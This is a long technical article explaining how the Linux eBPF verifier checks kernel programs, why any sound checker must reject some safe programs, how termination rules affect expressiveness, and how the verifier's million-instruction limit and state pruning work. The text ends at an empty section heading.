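# The expressiveness cost of conservative code verifiers: eBPF's loop rules, complexity limits and false rejections

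## How the eBPF verifier decides whether a program may run

eBPF is a system that lets users load small programs into a running operating system kernel, chiefly Linux. The kernel is the core of the operating system: it controls memory, devices and access to the processor. Changing it normally means writing kernel code, testing it and restarting every machine that needs the change. An eBPF program goes in without a restart. It attaches to a chosen point in the kernel, a hook, and runs whenever execution reaches that point, for example when a packet arrives from the network. Engineers use such programs to absorb network attacks, balance traffic between servers, profile software and enforce security policies.

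Before an eBPF program can run, the kernel's verifier analyses it and accepts or rejects it. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

The original Berkeley Packet Filter dates from the early 1990s, and tools such as tcpdump still use it to select network packets. The kernel checks each read from a packet while the filter runs, and stops the filter if a read falls outside the packet (Yu, 2026, *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*). eBPF, which entered Linux in December 2014, moved most of these checks to when the program is loaded.

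### From C source to native code

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) follows a short program that drops every incoming IPv4 packet carrying UDP, a common transport protocol. The program attaches to a hook in the network driver and runs before the rest of the kernel's networking code. For each packet, the kernel passes the program a pointer to a small structure, the context, which supplies two addresses. `data` is the address of the packet's first byte, and `data_end` is the address just past its last byte.

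To find out whether a packet is IPv4, the program must read a two-byte type field at bytes 12 and 13 of the packet's 14-byte Ethernet header. In C, the check and the read look roughly like this:

```c
if (data + 14 > data_end)       /* fewer than 14 bytes? */
    return XDP_PASS;            /* leave the packet alone */
type = *(__u16 *)(data + 12);   /* read bytes 12 and 13 */
```

The clang compiler turns the C source into bytecode, which consists of instructions for an abstract machine with eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10, and a 512-byte stack. A loading tool then submits the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf()` system call with the command `BPF_PROG_LOAD`, which starts the verifier. If the verifier rejects the program, the call returns an error. If it accepts the program, the kernel's just-in-time compiler translates the bytecode into the processor's native instructions, mostly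 one for one, and the call returns a handle to the loaded program. The tool then uses a second command to attach the program to a network device, and from then on the program runs for every packet the device receives.

The verifier checks the compiled bytecode, not the source, so the same C code can pass or fail depending on the compiler and its settings.

Native code inside the kernel runs without the hardware barriers that keep one ordinary process out of another's memory. Without the `if`, the read would return two bytes from beyond the end of a ten-byte packet, possibly someone else's data. A write in the same place would corrupt that memory, and a bad pointer could crash the machine. An endless loop is just as serious. Wang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Research Update* that the kernel disables preemption while an eBPF program runs, so the scheduler cannot take the processor away from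 it. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier* page, such strict checking is accepted because a program that has passed needs no slow checks at run time and executes at native speed.

### What the verifier checks

A program is safe in this sense if it has a specific set of properties for every possible input. Gbadamosi and colleagues list most of these properties. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter list that also covers the stack.

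- The program reads and writes only memory that it may use, within bounds, and never after the kernel has freed it.
- It treats data as the type it really is. A plain number cannot serve as a pointer.
- Before it exits, it releases every lock, memory allocation and reference to a kernel object that it has acquired. It normally holds one lock at a time, which prevents two programs from blocking each other forever.
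- It does not leak kernel addresses or leftover kernel data to places where ordinary users could read them.
- It terminates.
- It does not overflow the kernel's stack, which has a small fixed size (four memory pages on common 64-bit Intel and AMD machines).

Other rules depend on the type of program. A tracing program may read kernel data but not change it, while a networking program may rewrite or drop packets but not alter kernel state. Each type also has its own set of helper functions, which are kernel functions that an eBPF program may call. The verifier checks the arguments of each call but does not analyse the helper's code, so the kernel developers who write helpers must make sure that code is safe.

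Nothing on the list concerns whether the program does what its author wanted. A filter that drops all the wrong packets can pass.

### The abstract state

The verifier first maps the possible jumps in the program, and rejects it if some instruction can never execute or a jump leads outside the code. It then simulates the program from the first instruction along its possible paths. At each point it keeps an abstract state, which records what each register and stack slot may hold, because it has no actual packet to work with. At the start, r1 holds a pointer to the context and r10 a pointer to the stack. The verifier treats the other registers as unwritten, and rejects a program that reads one before writing to it.

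The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page traces the Ethernet read for a closely related type of program, a traffic classifier. Put into words, its six instructions and their effect on the abstract state are:

| Instruction | Abstract state afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Load `data_end` into r4 | r4: end of packet |
| 2. Load `data` into r3 | r3: packet pointer, offset 0, no bytes proven readable |
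| 3. Copy r3 into r5 | r5: the same as r3 |
| 4. Add 14 to r5 | r5: packet pointer, offset 14 |
| 5. If r5 > r4, jump to the exit | If there is no jump: 14 bytes proven readable from r3 |
| 6. Read two bytes at r3 + 12 into r0 | Accepted, since 12 + 2 ≤ 14. r0: a number from 0 to 65,535 |

Instruction 5 compares r5 with the end of the packet. The verifier also applies the result to r3, because it has recorded that both pointers share a base and differ by exactly 14 bytes. Without this comparison, the verifier would count zero readable bytes starting at r3 and reject instruction 6.

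For a number, the verifier tracks a range of possible values and whatever it can establish about individual bits. If a program loads a single byte from a packet, the register holds a value from 0 to 255. After multiplication by 14, the upper limit is 3,570, and the lowest bit must be zero because 14 is even. Knowing individual bits helps the verifier prove that a memory access is aligned. The representation keeps changing. Linux 7.2, released in August 2026, replaced eight bounds for each register with two ranges that wrap around like arcs on a clock face.

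Comparisons narrow the range of values a register may hold. If the range is 10 to 30 and the program tests whether the value exceeds 20, the verifier splits the state in two. It follows the branch with 10 to 20 first and saves the branch with 21 to 30 for later.

Yu's slides show how this makes a memory access acceptable. A program uses a helper function to copy `len` bytes into an eight-byte buffer at the top of its stack. It reads `len` from a map, a data store that eBPF programs share with ordinary software, so the verifier must at first allow for any 64-bit number. Before the copy, the program exits if `len` is greater than 8, which leaves 0 to 8, and exits if `len` is less than 1, which leaves 1 to 8. Even an 8-byte copy fits in the buffer, so the verifier can accept the call.

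The number of paths grows quickly with the number of branches. State pruning lets the verifier skip the rest of some paths, because a state it has already verified covers the current one. For example, suppose the verifier has found the rest of a program safe when r3 points to 14 readable bytes. If it returns to the same instruction with 20 readable bytes and everything else equal, it doesn't need to check the rest again.

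### Safe programs and accepted programs

An eBPF program is safe if it follows the rules on every input. Ideally, the verifier would accept all safe programs and no others.

A verifier makes a false rejection when it refuses a program that would be safe on every input, and a false acceptance when it admits one that misbehaves on some input. It is sound if it never makes a false acceptance. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that refused every program would be sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many of the safe programs it accepts.

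Both errors can come from the same record of register values. In 2016, Linux 4.9 kept a single minimum and a single maximum for each register. Yu describes a program that tests an unknown number twice. The first test treats the number as unsigned and always passes, but the verifier concluded from it that the number was at least 0. The second test treats the number as signed and establishes that it is at most 1. The verifier therefore recorded a range of 0 to 1 and allowed a write at that offset. But −8 also passes both tests, because its bits represent a very large number when read as unsigned, so the write could land eight bytes before the object. Linux 4.14 fixed this false acceptance by tracking signed and unsigned ranges separately.

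A verifier can also make the opposite error and reject a safe program. Suppose register r6 holds a value from 0 to 8, and the program sets r9 to r6 + 8, so r9 holds a value from 8 to 16. The program then checks that r6 is at most 3. If the check passes, r9 is at most 11, so a one-byte read at offset r9 in a 12-byte object is safe. A verifier that tracks each register's range independently still uses the range 8 to 16 for r9 and rejects the read. Since 2024, Linux has tracked when one register equals another plus a constant, but it does not track many other relations between registers.

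The Linux verifier is meant to be sound, but nobody has proved that it is. Researchers have proved parts of its arithmetic correct, but Wang and Zhang know of no such proof for the path-by-path analysis as a whole. They attribute over 90 per cent of the verifier's catalogued vulnerabilities in the past decade to that analysis. The verifier therefore errs in both directions, as Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) also observed. Its bugs can let malicious programs through, and its strictness shuts out many safe ones.

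### Three reasons for a refusal

A rejection can mean that the program is unsafe, that it is safe but the verifier cannot prove it, or that the verifier hit its complexity limit before finishing the analysis.

One kernel test case is an unsafe program that correctly checks a packet pointer, calls a function that may move the packet's data, and then writes through the old pointer. After the call, the check no longer guarantees that the pointer is valid, so the write could land in unrelated memory.

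The verifier cannot distinguish between the first two reasons. In both cases it fails to establish a required condition, and it cannot determine whether the fault lies in the program or in the analysis. The redesigned error reports that Dwivedi (2026) introduces for Linux 7.3, in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*, reflect this limitation. One includes the explanation that the verifier "cannot prove offset + access_size <= object_size". In the test behind that message, the program never limits the offset, so the access could go out of bounds. A safe program could receive the same message if the verifier had lost track of the offset's range.

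Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* that the verifier's error messages do little to distinguish the causes of rejection. They collected 936 reports of rejected programs and reproduced 235 of the rejections on one recent kernel. The most common message, which says that the program used a plain number where a pointer was required, was the final message in 28 of the 235 cases and covered nine kinds of mistake. It also appeared when the source contained no mistake. In one such program, the C code checks its pointer properly, but the compiler merged two branches in a way that hid the pointer's type from the verifier.

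In 191 of the 235 cases, the repair changed the program's source, and Zheng and colleagues count these as program bugs. In the other 44, the source was correct and the repair changed the compiler, the environment or the verifier. These shares are not error rates, because the sample includes the kernel's own tests, some of which are written to be rejected, and because changing the source to satisfy the verifier does not by itself show that the original program could have misbehaved.

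The third reason for rejection, exceeding a limit, is easier to recognise. The verifier counts the instructions it processes and rejects a program when the count reaches a fixed limit, currently one million. It has other limits too, such as one on the number of branches waiting in the queue. Wang and Zhang found that error messages about limits usually contain phrases like "too many" or "too complex", whereas those from security checks tend to use words like "invalid". Jia and colleagues stress that a rejection for exceeding a limit does not indicate whether the program is safe. Both an endless loop and a long, harmless program with many branches can reach the instruction limit.

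### Who may load a program

For some years, any user of a Linux machine could load two of the roughly thirty types of eBPF program, both of which could only read and drop packets. eBPF's developers decided to disable this unprivileged loading by default after the discovery of Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors predict branches and run code before they know whether it should run. An eBPF program could pass the verifier and still leak kernel memory through the traces this early execution leaves behind. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk in which Alexei Starovoitov, the creator of eBPF, explained that new Spectre variants kept appearing while the unprivileged program types had only a handful of users.

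Administrators can let unprivileged users load programs again through the `unprivileged_bpf_disabled` setting, but distributions generally advise against it. Ubuntu's *Disable unprivileged BPF by default* cites the many past security problems, and a notice on Openwall's security mailing list (August 2025) urged distributions to keep access closed. While access is closed, a process needs the `CAP_BPF` permission to load a program. Useful networking programs further require permission to administer the network, and useful tracing programs require permission to read kernel memory. The broad administrator's permission, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, is also enough.

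eBPF programs are therefore now loaded mostly by administrators and the software they trust. Jia and colleagues call this safety model non-adversarial, meaning that the checks exist to keep programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel, not to stop a determined attacker who already has these permissions. Starovoitov similarly compares `CAP_BPF` to the permission to load kernel modules, which are ordinary kernel code that no verifier examines and that can crash the machine.

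Not everyone accepts the comparison. Starovoitov considers it a mistake that every verifier bug still receives an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One reader of Edge's article replied that such a bug is more likely to let an attacker run code or read secrets than to crash the machine, and that the verifier either is a security boundary or is not. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* excludes from its definition of a vulnerability any action that a user's existing privileges permit. Its examples include the permission to load modules, but it does not mention `CAP_BPF`, so it does not settle the matter.

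## Why a checker that always answers must refuse some safe programs

In a language with unrestricted loops and unlimited memory, any sound checker that always gives an answer must refuse some safe programs. This follows from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. Better engineering can reduce these false rejections but cannot eliminate them. eBPF restricts both loops and memory, so a further argument is needed to show how much of the result applies to its programs.

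### The proof

Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) gives a short proof in Python. Suppose somebody has written a function `halts` that always returns the right answer. We could then write a program `weird` that takes the text of a program as input and calls `halts` to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, `weird` loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. If we run `weird` on its own text, whatever `halts` returns is wrong, so no such function can exist.

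To get from halting to safety, take any program M that only calculates and never touches forbidden memory, and build a longer program around it:

```
run M
make a forbidden memory access
```

If safety means only memory safety, a program can run forever and still be safe. A program might simulate a Turing machine M on its first line and make an invalid memory access on its second. The second line executes if and only if M halts, so the program is safe exactly when M never halts. A checker that always stopped and accepted exactly the safe programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So any checker that always stops and never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones.

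eBPF also requires programs to terminate, and under that rule the two-line program is unsafe whatever M does. Replacing the second line with an ordinary exit repairs the argument, because the new program is safe exactly when M halts.

For any given sound checker, we can construct a safe program that it refuses. Let W be a program that runs the checker on W's own text (a standard technique lets a program reproduce its own text), then makes a forbidden access if the checker accepts and exits if it refuses. The checker cannot accept W, because W would then make the forbidden access. So it refuses W, which exits harmlessly. But W is a peculiar program that contains a complete copy of its checker and has no practical use, and the proof gives no reason to expect useful programs among the refused ones. Meyer and Ritchie made a similar point about compilers in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967):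 no algorithm can find every possible improvement to a program's code, but this hardly hinders anyone who wants to improve large classes of common programs.

Rice's theorem extends the result from safety to behaviour in general. It covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide it for every program. matklad's proof uses a program that loops forever and a second program that differs from it in the property. It again builds a program that runs M first, this time followed by the second program. The combined program behaves like the second program if M halts and like the endless loop if M does not, so deciding the property would reveal whether M halts. Memory safety falls under the theorem if a forbidden access counts as one of the possible results of a run. The theorem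 does not cover questions about a program's text, and an algorithm can easily determine whether a program is shorter than 4 kilobytes or whether one of its jumps leads outside the code.

### Finite memory and the cost of certainty

In the summer of 2019, when Linux was about to allow bounded loops in eBPF programs, readers of the news site LWN argued about what the halting problem means for eBPF. laarmen (2019), in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, asked whether anybody had proved that the verifier itself halts. Another reader, johill, replied that it always does, "simply because it gives up after a while", and quoted the line of kernel code that limits it to one million processed instructions.

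Another reader, massimiliano, noted in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019) that a BPF program has a bounded number of states, but still thought the halting problem relevant because the verifier itself could in principle run forever. The bounded number of states suggests an objection to applying the theory to BPF programs at all, since the proofs above assume unlimited memory. A state is everything in the program's registers and memory, together with its position in the code. If the next step depends only on the state, a program that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. A checker could therefore run the program on one input and record every state. After a finite time the program must exit, break a rule or repeat a state, and each outcome settles the question for that input. The checker could then do the same for each remaining input until it had tried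 them all, so safety on a real machine is decidable in principle.

The objection is correct, but the method would take too long to be useful. The ten registers that an eBPF program can write to and its 512-byte stack hold 4,736 bits, which allows more than 10^1,425 combinations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even checking only the inputs would take too long. A program that reads one 64-bit number from a map has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that tested a billion of them per second would need 584 years.

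Banning loops does not remove the problem. A program without loops could read 200 bits from a packet, evaluate a logical formula on them, and make a forbidden access if the formula is true. The program is safe exactly when no setting of the bits makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem for which the general methods in use can take time exponential in the number of bits. The verifier avoids such searches by covering many states with one abstract state, which makes it less precise.

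### Which functions a terminating language can compute

A language can be called expressive because it can compute many functions, or because it lets programmers write those functions in a convenient form and at a reasonable length. Requiring every program to terminate affects these two kinds of expressiveness very differently.

Meyer and Ritchie (the latter being Dennis Ritchie, who went on to create C) studied the effect on computable functions with a tiny language called LOOP. Its programs work on registers that hold non-negative integers of any size, and it has five instructions: `X = Y`, `X = X + 1`, `X = 0`, `LOOP X` and `END`. The code between `LOOP X` and `END` runs as many times as the number in X at the moment the loop starts. Later changes to X make no difference, so this program doubles X and stops:

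```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Every LOOP program halts, because the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop begins. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions built from a few trivial ones, such as adding 1, by using the output of one function as the input to another and by primitive recursion. Primitive recursion starts from a given f(x, 0) and defines f(x, y + 1) from x, y and f(x, y). The primitive recursive functions include addition, multiplication, powers and the function that returns the x-th prime number.

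To find a function that LOOP cannot compute, one has to look at functions that grow extremely fast. Meyer and Ritchie defined a series of functions in which each applies the previous one repeatedly. For positive x, f₁(x) is 2x, f₂(x) is 2^x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f₃(4) is 65,536. They proved that if a program has k instructions and loops nested n deep, applying fₙ k times to its largest input gives an upper bound on the number of steps it takes. The function fₓ(x) eventually outgrows all these bounds, so no LOOP program computes it. A general program can, but the time required is impractically long. Meyer and Ritchie remarked that a program whose running time has no bound smaller than f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, since for inputs above two it would outlast the Milky Way.

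A richer terminating language could compute more functions than LOOP, but none can compute every function computed by general programs that always end. The mailing-list post *on termination* gives the argument. Number the programs of the language, and let `evil(n)` be 1 plus the result of program n on input n. Since every program in the language ends, `evil` always ends too. If the language could express `evil`, that program would have some number k, and `evil(k)` would equal 1 + `evil(k)`, which is impossible. The language therefore can't express its own interpreter either, since `evil` needs only that interpreter and one addition.

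The loss is even smaller for eBPF, because a network packet has a maximum size and a function with finitely many possible inputs can be computed without loops. ibukanov (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, noted that a programmer can always replace a bounded loop by repeating its code up to the maximum number of iterations. For example, a program can add up the bytes of a 1,500-byte packet with either one short loop or 1,500 copies of the loop's body.

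### How long the programs must be

Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, looked for a precise way to compare languages that can all compute the same functions. Suppose one language is another plus an extra construct. The construct adds no expressive power if a mechanical translation can remove it, keep the structure of everything the smaller language already had, and produce a valid program in that language that terminates exactly when the original does. For example, `repeat … until` adds no power to a language that has `while`, because the translation can write the loop body once and then repeat it in a `while` loop with the condition negated. A construct does add power when removing it forces a reorganisation of the whole program.

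This definition accounts for convenience but not program length. A loop that always runs 100 times passes the test, since 100 copies of its body can replace it without changing the rest of the program. But where program size is limited, those 100 copies may put the program over a limit that it would meet with one.

Manuel Blum's 1967 paper *On the size of machines* shows that requiring every program to halt can make some programs much longer. Suppose that every program in a language L halts, that an algorithm can list L's programs, and that L can at least store any finite table of values. Then for any increasing computable function B, such as B(n) = 2^(2^n), some function f that L can express has a program of some length n in an unrestricted language, while every program for f in L is longer than B(n).

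The proof adapts the argument about `evil`. For a large number n, list all programs in L of length at most B(n). There are finitely many, say N. Let f(i) be 1 plus the result of the i-th program on input i, for i from 1 to N, and let f be 0 everywhere else. Then f differs from the i-th program on input i, so no program in L of length B(n) or less computes f. L can still express f as a table with N entries. A general program for f needs only an interpreter for L, this recipe and the number n. Only the digits of n take more room as n grows, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n.

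The short program always ends, because every program in L ends, but nothing in its own code guarantees this. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains the theorem by saying that code in a terminating language has to contain the proof that it ends, whereas in a general language the programmer is responsible for that proof. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) adds that the saving can be unlimited because a program's length and its running time are independent.

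Blum's theorem guarantees that bad cases exist, but f is as contrived as W. Evidence about ordinary programs comes from David Turner, who argued for languages in which every program ends. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) presented this as a choice between security and universality, and suggested that the choice of universality had been premature. His main argument was that termination makes programs easier to reason about. In an ordinary language, one cannot assume that e − e = 0, because calculating e might never finish.

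Turner estimated, from personal impression rather than a count, that around 80 per cent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit a simple rule that a function may call itself only on a component of its input. Turner's language was more powerful than LOOP. Many of the other algorithms needed only a change of method. For instance, the sorting algorithm Quicksort breaks the rule, but a version that first builds a tree follows it and makes exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was harder to express naturally. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* warns that the standard ways of forcing Euclid's algorithm into such a language add a hidden counter that counts down by ones, which makes the program slow.

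Some software, such as an operating system, is supposed to run indefinitely. Turner accommodated it by separating finite data from potentially infinite "codata", an approach that *Total Functional Programming* developed further in 2004. A program may produce an endless stream of responses as long as it produces each one in finite time. eBPF programs work much like this. Each packet starts a new run that has to end, and maps carry information from one run to the next.

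### Giving any program a step budget

The hidden timer also provides a way to make any program terminate. Take a program P and a number T, and run P like this:

```c
steps = T;
while (steps > 0 && !finished) {
    /* carry out the next instruction of P */
    steps = steps - 1;
}
```

A program P can be given a counter that stops it after at most T instructions. The new program returns the same result as P on every input for which P finishes within T steps, and stops early on the others. T may depend on the input, for example a thousand steps for each byte of a packet. Turner called this a sledge-hammer approach, and Meyer and Ritchie used it in a proof, with a flag in each instruction to mark which one comes next. The `may_goto` instruction in Linux uses a similar counter.

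The construction adds only a few lines to P, plus T, written either as a number or as a calculation. This is consistent with Blum's theorem because no short program in L can calculate a large enough T for Blum's function f. If one could, L could also compute f with a short program by counting down from T (assuming that L, like LOOP, can run a counted loop), and the theorem rules that out. The short general program for f must therefore run for longer than any short program in L can express. Nothing in a kernel runs for remotely that long, and a budget of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down.

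A termination rule by itself therefore does not prevent a kernel program from computing anything it could otherwise compute in an acceptable time, and developers have run the game DOOM in eBPF. The rule also does not have to make programs much longer. The counter's drawbacks are that it adds a test while the program runs and that developers have to choose T and handle runs that stop halfway through their work.

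Termination alone is also of little use. In the LWN discussion that ibukanov's comment started, a reader, mina86, pointed out that a BPF program that ends after an hour is in practice as unsafe as one that never ends, and proposed limiting the number of instructions at run time. Another reader, matthias, preferred a proof in advance, because a proven program needs no counter and its author can be certain that the kernel will never stop it early.

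If a checker requires advance proof that a program ends, somebody must find that proof. One famous loop halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture holds that this loop ends for every positive starting number, and *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* noted in 2014 that a proof had eluded mathematicians for decades. A checker that demands a proof for every starting number would have to refuse the loop until it had one. If the loop is limited to 10,000 steps, it ends when it reaches 1 or runs out of steps, whether or not the conjecture is true.

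The budget does not help with the other safety rules. A general program can read a number t, run M for at most t steps, and make a forbidden access if M has halted by then. This program always terminates, but it is safe on every input exactly when M never halts. So a checker must still refuse some programs that would never touch forbidden memory, even if every program it checks is guaranteed to terminate.

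## Limits on program size and on the verifier's own work

The verifier's limit of one million processed instructions is also a step budget, but for the analysis rather than the running program. People often mistake it for a limit on the program's length or on the number of instructions the processor may execute.

Tardy and Chaignon (2025), in *Making Sense of State Pruning*, explain how the verifier keeps its work manageable. Their Linux Plumbers Conference slides start from a program like this one:

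```
1: ...
2: if (condition) goto 4
3: ...
4: ...
5: ...
6: exit
```

The program has six instructions, and each run executes five or six of them, depending on the condition. The verifier has to cover both outcomes, so it goes through instructions 1 to 6, returns to the jump, and goes through 4, 5 and 6 again. Without shortcuts, it processes nine instructions in total.

A program can also execute far more instructions in one run than the verifier processed. For example, the helper function `bpf_loop` can call part of the program thousands of times, although the verifier examines that part only a few times.

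An error message can name the wrong limit. In 2022, a router program of 5,415 instructions failed to load because the verifier exceeded its limit of one million processed instructions. The loading library reported instead that the program was too large and could have at most 4,096 instructions, a limit that no longer applied to it.

### How the limits changed

The first eBPF kernel, Linux 3.18, limited a program's length to 4,096 instructions and the number of instructions the verifier could process to 32,768. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021), from Cilium, a networking project built on eBPF, reports that the developers raised the processing limit to 64k in Linux 4.7, 96k in 4.12 and 128k in 4.14, but left the length limit unchanged. In *bpf bounded loops*, Starovoitov (2016) expected to keep the 4,096 limit because nobody had asked for more.

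A little over two years later, Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, proposed raising both limits to one million instructions because the verifier had become faster. A typical x86 machine could now process a million instructions in a tenth of a second, and a kernel built with heavy debugging checks needed about one second. Before these improvements, specially crafted programs had kept the verifier busy for several seconds even under the lower limit. He added that the old length limit had confused users, since the verifier could reject a program of a few hundred instructions as too complex.

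The change took effect in Linux 5.2. A program without branches can now be up to a million instructions long, but most programs reach the limit on processed instructions at a much shorter length. Where an administrator lets unprivileged users load programs, those programs are still limited to 4,096 instructions.

The verifier's limit of one million instructions was still in place in September 2026, according to eBPF Docs, and kernel developers still considered it a problem. The Cilium project wrote in 2021 that most programs would never reach the limit, although its own developers regularly adjusted their code to stay below it. In 2025, Starovoitov said that a million "felt big in 2019" but that programs now often hit it.

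Loops are one reason programs can reach the verifier's limit of one million processed instructions. Linux began to accept loops in version 5.3, one release after it set that limit. Zingerman (2026) explains in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that the verifier explores a loop one iteration at a time, so nested loops can reach the limit even when each has a modest bound.

### Why the work grows faster than the program

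Branches alone can exhaust the budget. A program might make k independent tests, each of which decides whether to skip one instruction, and then exit. It has 2k + 1 instructions and 2^k possible paths. Let V(k) be the number of instructions the verifier processes if it follows every branch to the exit. It processes the first test once and the instruction that test may skip once. It then processes the remaining k − 1 tests and what follows them twice, once for each outcome of the first test, so V(k) = 2V(k − 1) + 2. Since V(0) = 1 for the exit, V(k) = 3 × 2^k − 2.

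| Tests | Program length | Most instructions executed in one run | Processed without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| 18 | 37 | 37 | 786,430 |
| 19 | 39 | 39 | 1,572,862 |

A harmless program of 39 instructions would therefore exceed the limit. State pruning usually prevents this. The developers added it to the kernel in September 2014, three days after the verifier itself. According to Tardy and Chaignon, it now makes up around 15 per cent of the verifier's code.

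The verifier prunes at selected instructions, mainly function calls and the sources and targets of jumps. At each one, it looks for a state it saved there earlier that covers the current one. Suppose instruction 3 in the six-instruction program changes nothing important. The verifier first follows the path through instruction 3 and saves the state at instruction 4. When it later jumps from 2 to 4, it finds a matching state and stops following that path, so it simulates six instructions instead of nine.

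A single register can prevent the match. The slides give an example that, slightly tidied, looks like this:

```
   r6 = r10               /* address of the top of the stack */
   if r0 == 0 goto L
   r6 += -8               /* one path lowers the address */
L: r7 = 42
   r0 = *(u64 *)(r6 - 8)  /* read from the stack */
```

At L, r6 holds one of two addresses, depending on the path. The program later reads through r6, so the verifier has to check the read for both addresses. The complete program has 10 instructions, and the verifier processes 13. The slides then insert `r6 = r10` just before the read. The program now overwrites the old value of r6 before using it, so the difference at L no longer matters and the paths merge. The program is now 11 instructions long, but the verifier processes only 12.

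Since 2017 the verifier has compared only live registers, which are those whose current values the program will still use. A second refinement, added in 2019, relies on the fact that a number's exact value often doesn't affect safety, as LWN's *Weekly Edition for December 25, 2025* (2025) explains. The verifier must know the range of a number used as an array index, for example, but a number that is only stored in a map can have any value. The verifier therefore marks a number as "precise" when a safety check depends on it, traces the mark back to the values from which the program calculated it, and ignores differences between unmarked numbers.

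The verifier could merge more paths by combining two different states into one that covers both. When an audience member at the talk suggested this, Chaignon replied that the Windows version of eBPF does it but the Linux verifier does not, though another listener pointed out that Linux does broaden some values in loops. Combining states saves work but loses precision, which can cause another kind of false rejection. If r1 is 2 on one path and 200 on the other, the combined range of 2 to 200 includes values that never occur, and one of them may fail a check that both real values pass.

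Saving and comparing states also takes time and memory, so the verifier does not save a state at every opportunity. Since Linux 5.3, it has normally processed at least two jumps and eight instructions between saves. Such rules of thumb make the verifier's total work hard to predict. *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs* (2025) recommends that kernel developers test their changes on Cilium's large programs, because a small change to pruning can raise or lower the verifier's work in unexpected places.

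Developers were still finding avoidable differences between states in 2026. When a program copies a number from one register to another, the verifier gives both the same identifier, so that a later test on one also narrows the range of the other. If the program then overwrites one of the registers, the identifier left on the other links it to nothing, but could still stop two otherwise equivalent states from matching. Mohan (2026), in *bpf*, proposed clearing these leftover identifiers and relaxing the comparison of the others.

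Mohan measured the effect on programs that schedule processes, on Meta's internal programs and on the kernel's own tests. For `rusty_set_cpumask`, part of a scheduler, the number of processed instructions fell by 27 per cent, from 4,478 to 3,259. The count for one of Meta's networking programs fell by only 7 per cent, from 651,697 to 602,873, but this reduction matters more because the program had been using almost two thirds of the budget. The published results include only programs whose count changed by more than 5 per cent, so they do not show the average reduction. Later in 2026, Starovoitov removed the identifiers from the development version of the verifier and replaced them with expressions that relate one register to another.

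### Functions checked once or at every call

The verifier handles functions within an eBPF program in two ways. When the program calls a static function (one declared with `static` in C), the verifier analyzes the function's body using everything it has established about the caller's registers. It does this at every call unless pruning lets it skip the repeated work. Since Linux 5.6 (2020), it has checked each global function separately, relying only on the declared types of the arguments. When the program calls one, the verifier checks that the arguments fit those types and then continues after the call.

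Suppose checking a function takes 1,000 visits and the program calls it from 50 places. A static function could then take 50,000 visits and a global one about 1,000. However, the verifier checks a global function without using what its callers have established about the range of a numeric argument. Suppose the function uses its argument as an index into an eight-element array, and every caller has established that the argument is between 0 and 7. If the function is static, the verifier can accept it as it stands. If it is global, the verifier assumes the argument could be any number and rejects the program until the author adds a bounds check that no caller needs. The verifier also treats a number returned by a global function as unknown, even if the function only returns 0 or 1.

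Checking a function once is sound only if the result holds for every caller. Some eBPF code may sleep (pause and wait), and the kernel can free certain objects during the wait unless the code takes precautions. Until September 2026, the verifier checked each global function as if it always ran in the same setting as the main program. But a program that could not sleep might call the function from a callback that could, and the function could then use an object after the kernel had freed it. The fix makes the verifier check a global function twice if callers of both kinds can reach it.

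*BPF verifier complexity limit* (viveksb007, 2026), a small test published by an individual developer, shows how much the arrangement of functions can matter. It compares two builds of one program on kernel 5.10. The program's outer loop runs 280 times, and each round calls a function named `walk`, which adds up 300 numbers from a map. The compiler inlined `walk` in one build, copying its body into the outer loop, and kept it as a separate function in the other.

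| Build | Program length | Processed instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlined | 38 | 1,000,001 | Refused |
| Separate function | 43 | 6,742 | Accepted |

In the inlined build, the verifier processes about 13 instructions for each round of the inner loop, so the full analysis would need roughly 280 × 300 × 13 = 1,092,000. Pruning does not help, because the outer loop's counter is part of the state and has a different value in every round. With 255 outer rounds, the program loaded after the verifier had processed 997,068 instructions. Each outer round adds about 3,900, so the 256th exceeded the limit.

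The counts are more convincing than viveksb007's explanation, which is that the separate function means less work for the verifier because it gets fresh registers without the outer counter, so its inner loop is analysed only once. `walk` is a static function, and when the verifier steps into one, it still compares the caller's registers as part of the state. The compiler may instead have moved the call out of the loop. `walk` only reads memory and receives the same pointer every time, so one call would give the same result as 280, and compilers can move a call more easily than a whole inner loop. If that happened, the accepted program would also do much less work at run time. The compiled bytecode would settle the question, but the test does not include it.

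### What the million measures

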